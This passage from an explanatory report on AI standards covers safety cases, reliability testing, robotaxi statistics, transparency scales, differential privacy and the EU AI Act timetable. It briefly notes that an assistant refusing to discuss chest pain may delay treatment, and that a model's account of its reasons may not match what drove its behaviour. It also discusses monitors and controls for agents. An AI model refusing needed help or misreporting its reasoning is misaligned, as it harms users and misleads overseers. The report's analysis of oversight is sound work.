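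UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that a robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers in central Phoenix. The developer then divides that claim into smaller ones, about pedestrians, maintenance or loss of the radio link, until each is supported by evidence such as a test result. UL 4600 has long lists of topics for the case to cover, but it prescribes no method and sets no pass mark. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats the UL 4600 safety case as the overarching one, to which work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 contributes.

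A good safety case should also include the ways it might be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Not All anquan Is the Same*, gives the example of a developer that claims to have a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified. An attacker who got past the signature check on software updates could change the threshold at which the car recognises objects. The safety claim would fail unless the developer showed that its update process prevents this.

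| Document | What the developer has to show | What an assessor can reject |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | Traceable requirements, methods suited to the level, hardware failure rates within the target | A requirement without a test, a method left out without good reason, a failure rate that is too high |
| TR 5469 | Nothing, since it only provides information | Nothing, though it may help an assessor ask better questions |
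| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI system and evidence that it meets them | A requirement without evidence, or data that do not cover the stated operating conditions |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that covers the listed topics | A claim without evidence, a missing topic or an objection left unanswered |

An assessor could not use any of the three documents written with AI in mind to reject a person detector for missing too many people, unless the developer had already committed to a limit. UL 4600 depends most on the assessor's judgement, because competent assessors can disagree about whether the argument in a safety case is convincing. A safety case is also hard to reuse, since it covers one system in one setting. The freedom to set their own limits and make their own arguments lets developers adopt better methods as researchers find them, but it makes assurance more expensive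 per product.

### How much testing would be enough

Whichever document applies, an assessor may want proof that the component itself rarely fails. Developers can get this from testing, but the amount of testing they need rises steeply with the reliability they claim.

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−*rn*). If testers see none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that a system fails less than once in ten million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3, testers need about 30 million hours without a failure. That would take one machine more than 3,400 years, or a thousand machines about 3.4 years. If one failure occurs,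 the total rises to about 47 million hours.

For a person detector, engineers could count encounters instead of hours. To show that it misses fewer than one person in 100,000, they need about 300,000 encounters without a miss. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects that many pictures in under three hours, but a hundred pictures of the same worker walking past amount to little more than one encounter. TR 5469 also warns that such statistics hold only if the test data are similar enough to the conditions in which the system is used. Simulation can supply millions of varied encounters, including some too dangerous to stage, but engineers then need evidence that the network responds to simulated people as it does to real ones.

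Conventional software would also need 30 million hours of operation to show its reliability through testing alone, but assessors can approve it without that because they can rely on a specification, reviewable code and prescribed methods. Developers can't fully provide that evidence for a neural network, so they depend more heavily on testing, which provides the weakest evidence at the high levels of reliability that safety functions need.

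Li's limit of one failure in 10,000 hours is much easier to test. Testing it takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a failure, which 100 cars could complete in under two weeks. But at an average of 25 miles an hour, the limit allows one failure every 250,000 miles. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the failures lead to a crash.

### What robotaxis have shown so far

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

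Commercial fleets have proved much larger than that. Waymo, an American robotaxi operator, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. It calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. Injuries are common enough for a fleet of this size to produce firm results. By RAND's figures, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet did no worse than human drivers.

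Waymo's cars had still not driven far enough to show a lower death rate than human drivers. Even if nobody had died, the upper bound would have been 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Waymo's total had grown by about 31 million miles in the last three months of that period, and at that pace it would reach 275 million miles around the end of 2026.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, but outsiders can check part of the data because operators in the United States must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator. The results apply to the cities and conditions in which its cars drove. A fleet that seldom injures anyone probably seldom kills anyone either, but this assumes that its crashes resemble those of human drivers. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, points out that one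 bad driver does less harm than a whole fleet making the same unsafe decision. Such a fault could go undetected through millions of ordinary miles.

### Why retraining weakens earlier evidence

Robotaxi operators also keep changing their software, so a total of 127 million miles covers many versions. The early miles are evidence about the current version only to the extent that it resembles the versions that drove them.

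Under IEC 61508's procedure for changes, engineers analyse the impact, check the changed module and any others it affects, and revalidate the whole system if necessary. In conventional software, a small change usually leaves most modules alone, and the evidence for those remains valid. Retraining can alter every number in a neural network at once, so engineers can't exempt any part from rechecking. A strict assessor would restart the count of failure-free hours at zero. A company that retrained its network every six weeks would then need nearly 30,000 machines running day and night to collect 30 million hours before the next retraining.

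This is too strict in most cases, since a retrained network usually gives the same answers as before on most inputs, and the developer can rerun every recorded test. But it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies. *Science of Safe AI* reports that developers in medicine lack statistical tools for retraining a model on new patients while keeping the evaluation rigorous.

TR 5469 suggests planning for changes during development, with a protocol for what should trigger an update and which checks should follow. Its grid also rules out learning during operation at every usage level except D. A person detector that kept learning in the warehouse would gradually become a different system from the one engineers tested.

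### Letting simpler parts carry the safety claim

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty if safety does not depend on the network. The safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue, in Zhao's summary, that high-risk systems should rely on several layers of protection rather than on a learned component that nobody can explain. These layers include monitors and simpler parts for which engineers can make a sound case.

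Skoglund and colleagues apply this to an electric car in which a neural network estimates how much charge the battery holds. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and give off gas. A simple conventional monitor measures voltage and temperature and blocks the network's output when the battery leaves the safe range. Engineers can build the monitor to a high SIL, while the network can provide better estimates in normal operation. If the monitor can't catch every dangerous failure, the network must meet part of the safety requirement itself, and engineers again face the problem of proving that it does.

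A battery suits this design because voltage and temperature are direct signs of danger. In the warehouse, a monitor would have to detect whether a person is in the way, the job the company wanted the network to do. The company could keep the laser scanner for the emergency stop and use the camera only to slow the robot down early, which would move the network from level A1 to C. That would be much easier to assess, but the company would have to pay for both sensors. A strict monitor can also cancel the benefit of the AI. TR 5469 notes that simple limits may constrain a network so much that it behaves like the limiter.

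Redundancy, in which two networks check the same scene, is less effective when the same causes make both networks fail. If each network misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss one person in a million. If one miss in twenty has a cause that affects both networks, such as low sun or a gap in shared training data, both miss about one person in 20,000. TR 5469 lists ways to make the networks differ, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors.

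Restricting where the system operates removes some of the inputs that nobody listed in advance. A warehouse operator can keep visitors out, keep the lighting constant and mark lanes for robots. Human supervision is less dependable. In an example from TR 5469, a driver takes over from an automated car without realizing that it was driving carefully because of black ice.

### General-purpose assistants

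These designs are much harder to apply to an assistant built on a language model. IEC 61508 defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, which leaves out defamation and unfair treatment. *Science of Safe AI* observes that safety depends on context and is less well defined for chatbots than for robots. Information about a lethal dose may help a nurse but endanger someone who is suicidal. Users can ask about anything, so the developer can't restrict the domain without giving up the product's generality. An assistant also often has no safe state. A warehouse robot is usually safe once it has stopped, but an assistant that refuses to discuss chest pain may delay treatment.

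A monitor has to interpret an answer to judge it, so in practice the monitor is often another language model. If the two models were trained on similar data, they may make the same mistakes. Test cases are less scarce than they are for robots, since a popular assistant can have millions of conversations a day. But the 3/*n* rule works only if somebody can recognise every failure, and *Science of Safe AI* notes that monitors in operation usually have no correct answer to compare the output with.

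Conventional safety engineering is easier to apply to agents, which are assistants that act through other software. A simple program can block payments above $500 or require a person's approval before an agent deletes files, without understanding the conversation that led to the request. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures that could support a functional safety analysis of agents, such as how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it.

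A safety claim about a customer's bank account can rest on a payment limit, but no comparable safeguard exists for the advice an assistant gives. Frontier developers currently address that gap with their own safety rules. An assistant whose advice had to meet a safety integrity level (SIL) would probably fall into Class III of TR 5469, where the objection that AI is too immature to standardise still holds.

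## Transparency and privacy standards

A buyer who can't find out how often an assistant gives dangerous advice can still ask how its developer built it and what happens to users' conversations. IEEE began writing standards on transparency and privacy in 2016. Both look easier to check than safety because an assessor can see, for example, whether a company has published its data sources. However, assessors can measure quite different things for each.

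### Graded levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, including robots, chatbots and loan software. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that IEEE later ratified it. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and understandable to the recipient.

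Different people need different information, so the standard has separate scales for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale starts at 0, for no transparency, and can go up to 5. Here are shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots.

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
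| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
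| 5 | No definition | Tools for visualising the log |

At each level, the assessor only has to decide whether the feature is present. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed product of the time would already have, and deliberately set some higher levels beyond the state of the art. This was sensible for an immature field because it gave developers a target without implying that the techniques to reach it already existed.

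Winfield and colleagues apply the standard to RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot on a remote server. An earlier risk assessment had identified the risks that a child could become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared about them, and that hackers could get hold of pictures and voice recordings. For the transparency assessment, they assume that the maker has since added a data recorder.

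| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that explains the risks, and an interactive guide online |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, with descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 2 | The data log |
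| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can read |

Two assessors would probably agree on most of this table, which is hard to achieve for a property as vague as transparency. But parents can't learn from it how the chatbot will answer a lonely child. The assessor gives credit for the manual's warning that a child may trust the bear too much, whether or not the warning works.

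A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A company could therefore claim compliance for a robot that only has a manual. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to claim compliance without further detail, and want companies to report the level for every group. Those levels would still need careful reading because the levels for users, unlike those for investigators, do not build on one another. A robot could reach level 4 for users without having a manual.

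### Disclosing a system that nobody understands

A company can reach some of the higher levels with paperwork alone. Winfield and colleagues also imagine a company called nextVac that plans a cleaning robot for hospitals and aims to reach level 4 for lawyers and expert witnesses. Its evidence is an ISO 9001 certificate, an ethical risk assessment, procedures for ethical governance and complete audit trails for all three, none of which concerns how the robot moves around patients.

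The technical scales have a similar gap. Suppose the warehouse robot with a neural network for detecting people keeps a log that meets level 3 for investigators. After an accident, the log contains the camera picture, the network's output of "no person" and the decision to drive on. Investigators can reconstruct the accident, but they still don't know why the network missed the worker or which people it will miss next. They wouldn't learn this from the millions of numbers inside the network either, if the company published them. Winfield and colleagues themselves ask whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but can't understand the behaviour that emerges. They report that the working group found deep neural networks especially difficult.

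Level 4, which requires reasons, seems to exclude such a system. In 2021 the two highest levels defined for users were also beyond what robots could do. A language model can now answer "why did you do that?" fluently, and an assessor can easily confirm that the function exists. The assessor will find it much harder to establish whether the answer is accurate, because a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its behaviour. Developers test for this, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of what three leading developers publish about their models' written reasoning, found that the three define terms such as faithfulness differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Explanations can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model.

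Disclosure is still useful because it lets other people check. At the higher levels for safety certifiers, the maker may have to hand over source code, test materials and details of the training data, and a certifier could then repeat the tests. A buyer who sees a 0 for accident investigators knows that nobody will be able to find out what went wrong after an accident, and can choose another product.

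### Lists of what to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792 has no levels. SC 42 prepared it with the European committee JTC 21 and published it in November 2025. It is a taxonomy, a classified list of the information that people might need about an AI system. ISO/IEC (2025) arrange the list in four parts:

- the context, including labour practices, consumer needs and environmental effects
- the system, including intended and precluded uses, limitations, logging and comparison with alternatives
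- the model, including how the developer built it, the hardware and the computing costs
- the datasets, including their origin, properties, biases and maintenance

The hiring firm could use the list to organise its documentation. Under "precluded uses", it might warn customers against ranking applications in languages it never tested the tool on. A buyer would notice if a rival used the same headings but left "data biases" empty.

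But the list does not specify how much a supplier has to fill in. In the 2024 draft, which SIST (2024) circulated in Slovenia, all four parts "can be considered" for a given system, and "can" does not express a requirement in ISO/IEC documents. The published edition also adds a section on constraints on disclosure, though a supplier may legitimately want to protect its trade secrets or other people's data.

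ISO/IEC also define transparency more loosely than IEEE does. They call a system transparent if stakeholders receive relevant information about it, and they don't mention what causes its behaviour. A supplier could meet that definition by publishing its data sources, limitations and intended uses, even if nobody could say why its tool ranks one applicant above another.

That question belongs to explainability, the subject of the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254. One common method is to tell a rejected applicant what change would have put them on the shortlist, such as two more years of experience. TS 6254 describes methods of this general kind and gives guidance on which suit which purposes and stages of the life cycle (ISO/IEC, 2025). An engineer can use it to choose a method, but it would be of little help to an assessor deciding whether an explanation was good enough. A European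 standard that will cover transparency under the AI Act was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

### What developers disclose without a binding standard

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked what large AI developers publish. Foundation models are general models, such as those behind chatbots, on which other companies build products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 indicators and gives a company one point for each on which it discloses enough. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as the main sources of licensed data or the energy used in training. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including whether outsiders could repeat the developer's risk tests. The last 36 cover what happens after release,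 such as who uses the model and whether the developer reports misuse.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers collected the information on the other six themselves, with some help from AI agents, and checked the agents' findings by hand. The companies could then clarify their practices and improve their disclosures.

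The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, and a middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and what effects that use has. Most published many test results, but no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

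The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so most of the earlier gain disappeared. The comparison is imperfect, because many indicators were replaced in 2025 and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that several others became stricter. The 2024 rise was also due in large part to a change of method that let companies publish new information in their reports to the index. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. IBM and Writer also improved their scores despite the stricter criteria.

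These results are discouraging for the view that good practice under self-regulation is enough. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that were scored in the index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did much better than those that serve consumers. Business customers can apparently get information by asking for it, which individual chatbot users can't do.

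The index also allows a small test of whether a governance certificate indicates public transparency. IBM, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division AWS all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from the same audit firm. IBM came first in the index, but Anthropic and Amazon were in the middle group, so a company can evidently satisfy that auditor without telling the public much.

The index awards the point for publishing a risk evaluation whether the results are good or bad, so IBM's 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than other developers' models. Developers can also release a model's weights while disclosing almost nothing about the data used to train it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied the index's criteria to what developers reveal about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Models whose weights anyone can download met an average of only 5 of 24 requirements, compared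 with 16 for those released as open source or in reproducible form.

Rankings also depend on what is measured. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on what they disclose about models after release. OpenAI came first and Meta last, and the average score was 44% of the available points. In the 2025 index, OpenAI was second to last among the six companies scored in every edition. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, asked 21 questions about documentation under the AI Act and gave 39 models an average score of 64%. These studies cover different things, so they don't contradict one another, but a buyer who wants to know which developer is the most transparent gets a different answer from each. A common standard could settle which questions are asked. It might not help buyers if developers increasingly make their disclosures in private, which can inform a regulator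 but not a buyer. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes this trend in both voluntary commitments and recent laws.

### Privacy as a way of running an organisation

Transparency and privacy can conflict. If RoboTED explained why it said something to a child, it might reveal personal information about that child. Most privacy standards deal with such risks by regulating how an organisation handles personal data.

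IEEE 7002-2022 is a privacy engineering standard. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the project behind it as setting requirements for the process of developing products that use the personal data of employees, customers or other people outside the organisation. In practice, the organisation identifies where its product uses personal data, assesses the effects on privacy, chooses safeguards and confirms that they are in place.

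ISO/IEC 27701 is a management system standard, like ISO/IEC 42001. The 2019 first edition was an add-on to the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. The October 2025 edition stands alone, so a company can get a privacy certificate without a security certificate, as the certification body DNV explains in *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released*. The standard applies both to organisations that decide how to use personal data and to those that process it for others. They have to assess privacy risks, record why they hold each kind of data and on what legal ground, limit what they collect, and respond to people who want to see, correct or delete their records. A European supplement was still a draft in 2026, according to SIST's *Privacy information management system per EN ISO/IEC 27701*.

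At the hiring firm, an auditor could pick a rejected applicant's deletion request and check that the record is gone from the database. But the firm may have trained its ranking model on the application before deleting it, and the deletion doesn't change the model. Attackers can sometimes tell from a model's answers whether a particular person's data was used to train it, or even extract some of the training text. A firm could therefore follow its privacy procedures and still release a model that reveals personal data.

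ISO/IEC 27091, from the ISO/IEC subcommittee for security and privacy (SC 27), is meant to help organisations with privacy risks specific to AI. The draft was open for public comment until 25 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and a catalogue entry dates the final draft 13 July 2026. ISO/IEC describe it as guidance on finding privacy risks throughout a system's life cycle, evaluating their consequences and treating them. An organisation could not be certified against guidance of this kind, and it does not guarantee a limit on how much a model may leak.

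### Differential privacy

A mathematical definition of such a limit does exist. Differential privacy compares what a procedure would produce with and without one person's data. The procedure, called *M* here, might publish a statistic or train a model, and it must involve some randomness. Take any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results. *M* is ε-differentially private if

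Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect the results. If ε is 0, the results are useless because they can't depend on anyone's data. If ε is 1, including a person can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. If ε is 10, the limit is e^10, about 22,000.

Suppose the hiring firm wants to publish how many of its 1,000 applicants declared a disability, and the true number is 83. One applicant can change the count by at most 1, so the firm can achieve ε-differential privacy by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. It then rounds the result to a whole number, which doesn't weaken the guarantee.

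| ε | Largest change in any probability | A 1 in 100,000 result could become at most | Chance that the published count is exactly 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 in 100,000 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 in 100,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 148 times | 148 in 100,000 | 92% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 22,026 in 100,000 | 99% |

At an ε of 10, the firm almost always publishes the true count, so somebody who knows the other 999 applicants' answers can work out the last one by subtraction. At an ε of 1, the same person would get only a weak hint, and a count that is off by one or two is just as useful for most purposes.

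Developers can train a neural network in a similar way. At each step, they cap each training example's influence on the model, add noise, and track the total privacy loss. They normally use a slightly weaker definition, which adds a second number, δ, to allow for a very small chance that the limit fails.

In March 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226). It helps people judge a supplier's claim and arranges the factors they should check as a pyramid. The value of ε is near the top, and it means little unless the layers beneath it are sound, down to the security of the original data.

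The protection a given ε provides depends on whether it applies to a record or a person, and to one release or all of them. If an ε of 1 applies to each record and a person has ten records in the dataset, the guarantee for that person is only an ε of 10. Privacy losses also add up across releases, so a firm that publishes ten statistics about the same people, each with an ε of 1, reaches a total of 10 as well. A supplier that advertises "ε = 1" could therefore be offering a factor of 2.7 or of 22,000, depending on what the ε covers.

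An assessor can check a claim of differential privacy in ways that don't work for a claim to "take privacy seriously". Experts can verify the proof and compare it with the code. They can also run the program many times on two datasets that differ in one record. If some result appears far more often with the record than the claimed privacy parameter, ε, allows, the claim is false. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Florian Tramèr and colleagues used such a test to show that a published training program was less private than claimed, despite the proof behind it. Such a test can refute a claim but not confirm it, because another pair of datasets might show a larger difference. The assessor still has to rely on the proof and on correct code to confirm the claim.

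### Measures and acceptable levels

Nobody has standardised how small ε should be. NIST explains how to evaluate a guarantee but does not set a required value, and projects have chosen very different ones. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 17.14, which corresponds to a factor of about 28 million, for the person-level data it released for redistricting after the 2020 census. Google trained its language model VaultGemma, released in 2025, with an ε of 2, but the guarantee covers single passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so it is weaker for a person who appears in many passages. The bound describes the worst case, and an attacker may learn far less than it permits. Still, the Census Bureau, Google and a supplier with an ε of 50 could all truthfully say that they used differential privacy.

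Standardising how something is measured is a different task from setting an acceptable level. The international standard for sound level meters, IEC 61672, specifies how accurately they must measure noise, while EU law limits workers' exposure to 87 decibels averaged over the working day. Engineers can settle questions of measurement by experiment, but setting a limit involves weighing workers' hearing against the cost of quieter machines, and there is no reason to expect engineers to be better at that than anyone else.

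The right balance between privacy and accuracy when setting ε depends on the data. Reducing ε from 10 to 1 makes the noise ten times larger, which hardly affects a count of 1,000 applicants but could make the figures unusable for a village with six cases of a rare disease. Those six patients may also suffer the most harm if somebody identifies them. A single limit for all products would be too strict for some uses and too loose for others, and suppliers would probably treat it as a target. Without a limit, buyers learn almost nothing from the label "differentially private" until the supplier states the value of ε.

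IEEE 7001 similarly provides a scale of transparency levels, sets a very low minimum, and leaves the choice of a suitable level to an ethical risk assessment. In functional safety, by contrast, SIL 3 fixes an acceptable failure rate, but assessors have no practical way to measure whether a neural network meets it.

The mathematics of differential privacy is settled, so the objection that AI is too immature to standardise is weak here. A standards committee could already require suppliers to state ε, δ, whose data the guarantee protects and the total privacy loss over all releases. Regulators could then set limits for particular uses, such as hospital statistics or models trained on job applications, and change them without revising the definition.

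## The European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets hardly any limits of this kind. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers to reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". EU legislators left the detail to harmonised standards, so the joint committee JTC 21 has to turn these phrases into requirements that a company can follow and an authority can check. The firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is waiting for these requirements, because the Act classifies tools that filter job applications as high-risk.

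### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards on 22 May 2023. The request covered risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, all due by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

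The first timetable was unrealistic. It allowed about 23 months for standards that, by Farance's estimate, typically take three to five years. The EU did not publish the final Act until July 2024, so for more than half of that time the committee was writing standards for an unfinished law.

The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with members of JTC 21, reports that the committee also declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO/IEC. The committee cited the "specificities of the European context". Joint development might have saved time, but the Commission's later rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that the committee had judged the law correctly. However, a company that sells worldwide may now have to meet two sets of criteria, and an assessment against one will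 not necessarily count for the other, which makes assurance harder to scale.

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the structure and scope of individual standards.

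The reviewers used the Commission's general checklist for harmonised standards. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that a company can demonstrate compliance objectively. It should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. A standard for ladders can meet all these criteria fairly easily, because the law requires the ladder to be strong enough, engineers know how much people weigh, and a laboratory can load the ladder until it bends.

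The criteria conflict for the ranking tool. JTC 21 could specify that a qualified older applicant must have at least 90% of an equally qualified younger applicant's chance of reaching the shortlist. That would remove the arbitrary choice, but the committee would be interpreting what the law means by acceptable risk. If it left the figure out, every company would choose its own.

The immaturity of AI therefore explains only part of the delay in standardising it. A requirement can be vague because methods are missing, or because engineers would rather not answer a political question. Drafts that don't fit together are a coordination problem, which better science would not have fixed.

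In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one based on the final Act and set a new deadline of August of that year. The new request also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small businesses and civil society take part.

Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, used 23 interviews to study how the standards would affect AI providers. Companies needed at least 12 months to put a standard into practice, but the timetable left them six to eight months from the expected publication to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to begin. The costs were hardest on small firms, which need many of the same procedures as a large company but have fewer staff to do the work and fewer products to spread the costs over. Small firms also found it harder to send experts to the committee.

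Interviews on this scale can't establish what compliance will cost a typical provider, and companies facing new duties have an interest in asking for more time. Still, 12 months is a plausible estimate for a firm that has to read several long documents, change how it develops its product, retest it, and document the changes and results.

### A small drafting group and a skipped vote

At their meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before it went to public enquiry as usual. If the enquiry result was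 positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

A committee normally revises its draft in response to comments between the enquiry and the formal vote. Under the new procedure, if the vote is skipped, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose a consumer organisation points out that a draft lets a hiring firm test its tool only on applicants who reached the shortlist, which misses everyone the tool wrongly rejected. If enough national bodies approve the draft anyway, the first edition will contain the flaw, and companies may rely on that edition until JTC 21 finishes the second.

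Members of the working groups also have reason to object. Many had negotiated over these drafts for years, but for six of the drafts, they could now only comment on what a smaller group had written. CEN and CENELEC reply that the measure is temporary and that they consulted the "Annex III organisations", which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in European standardisation. The Commission must also still assess each standard before citing it, and could refuse to cite one with a serious flaw.

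Even this faster schedule was too slow for the law as it then stood. Providers of hiring tools had to comply from 2 August 2026, but the new target for the standards was the last quarter of that year.

### Postponing the duties

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission presented a package to simplify EU digital rules on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the duties for high-risk AI would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than set final dates. Parliament and the member states dropped the need for this confirmation and kept fixed dates.

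The result is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the hiring firm would have had to comply.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
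|---|---|---|
| Systems in uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the recitals, the legislators explain that the late standards had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". They also blame member states' delays in setting up supervision and conformity assessment, so finished standards alone would not have made the Act ready to apply.

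The standards are legally voluntary, and a provider may show compliance with the Act in another way. The postponement shows that this option was of little practical use. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho notes in a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance with EU product safety law. A small company can hardly develop its own method for proving that its system's accuracy is "appropriate" and then defend that method before regulators in several countries.

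The delay harms the people the Act is meant to protect. If the ranking tool wrongly rejects 300 older applicants a year, as in the earlier example, it will wrongly reject 400 during the extra 16 months. Those applicants can still sue under discrimination law, if they find out. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so the postponement gives companies more time to sell systems that may never have to meet the requirements.

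The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the grounds on which AI in a product can count as high-risk. A component now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not count. In a lift, for example, AI that detects people in the doorway would qualify, but AI that predicts demand to shorten waiting times would not. The distinction makes sense, but it gives manufacturers a reason to describe a borderline function as a convenience.

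### What EN 18286 requires

JTC 21 finished its first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, shortly before the postponement took effect. It was approved in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes the reaction of ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standardisation, whose experts had worked on the text from the beginning. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

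EN 18286 sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, and adds guidance on how to meet them. JTC 21 wrote it to support Article 17 of the Act. That article requires a firm that provides a hiring tool, for example, to have a written strategy for complying with the Act, including how it will handle changes to the tool. The firm must also set procedures for designing the tool and verifying the design, and decide which tests to run before, during and after development, and how often. Its rules on data must cover everything from collection and labelling to storage and deletion.

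Other parts of the system apply after the firm has sold the tool, when it has to monitor how the tool performs for its customers, report serious incidents, and know who answers questions from authorities and customers. It must also keep records, plan its resources and set out what each manager is responsible for.

Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42001, except that the hiring firm can't choose a convenient scope.

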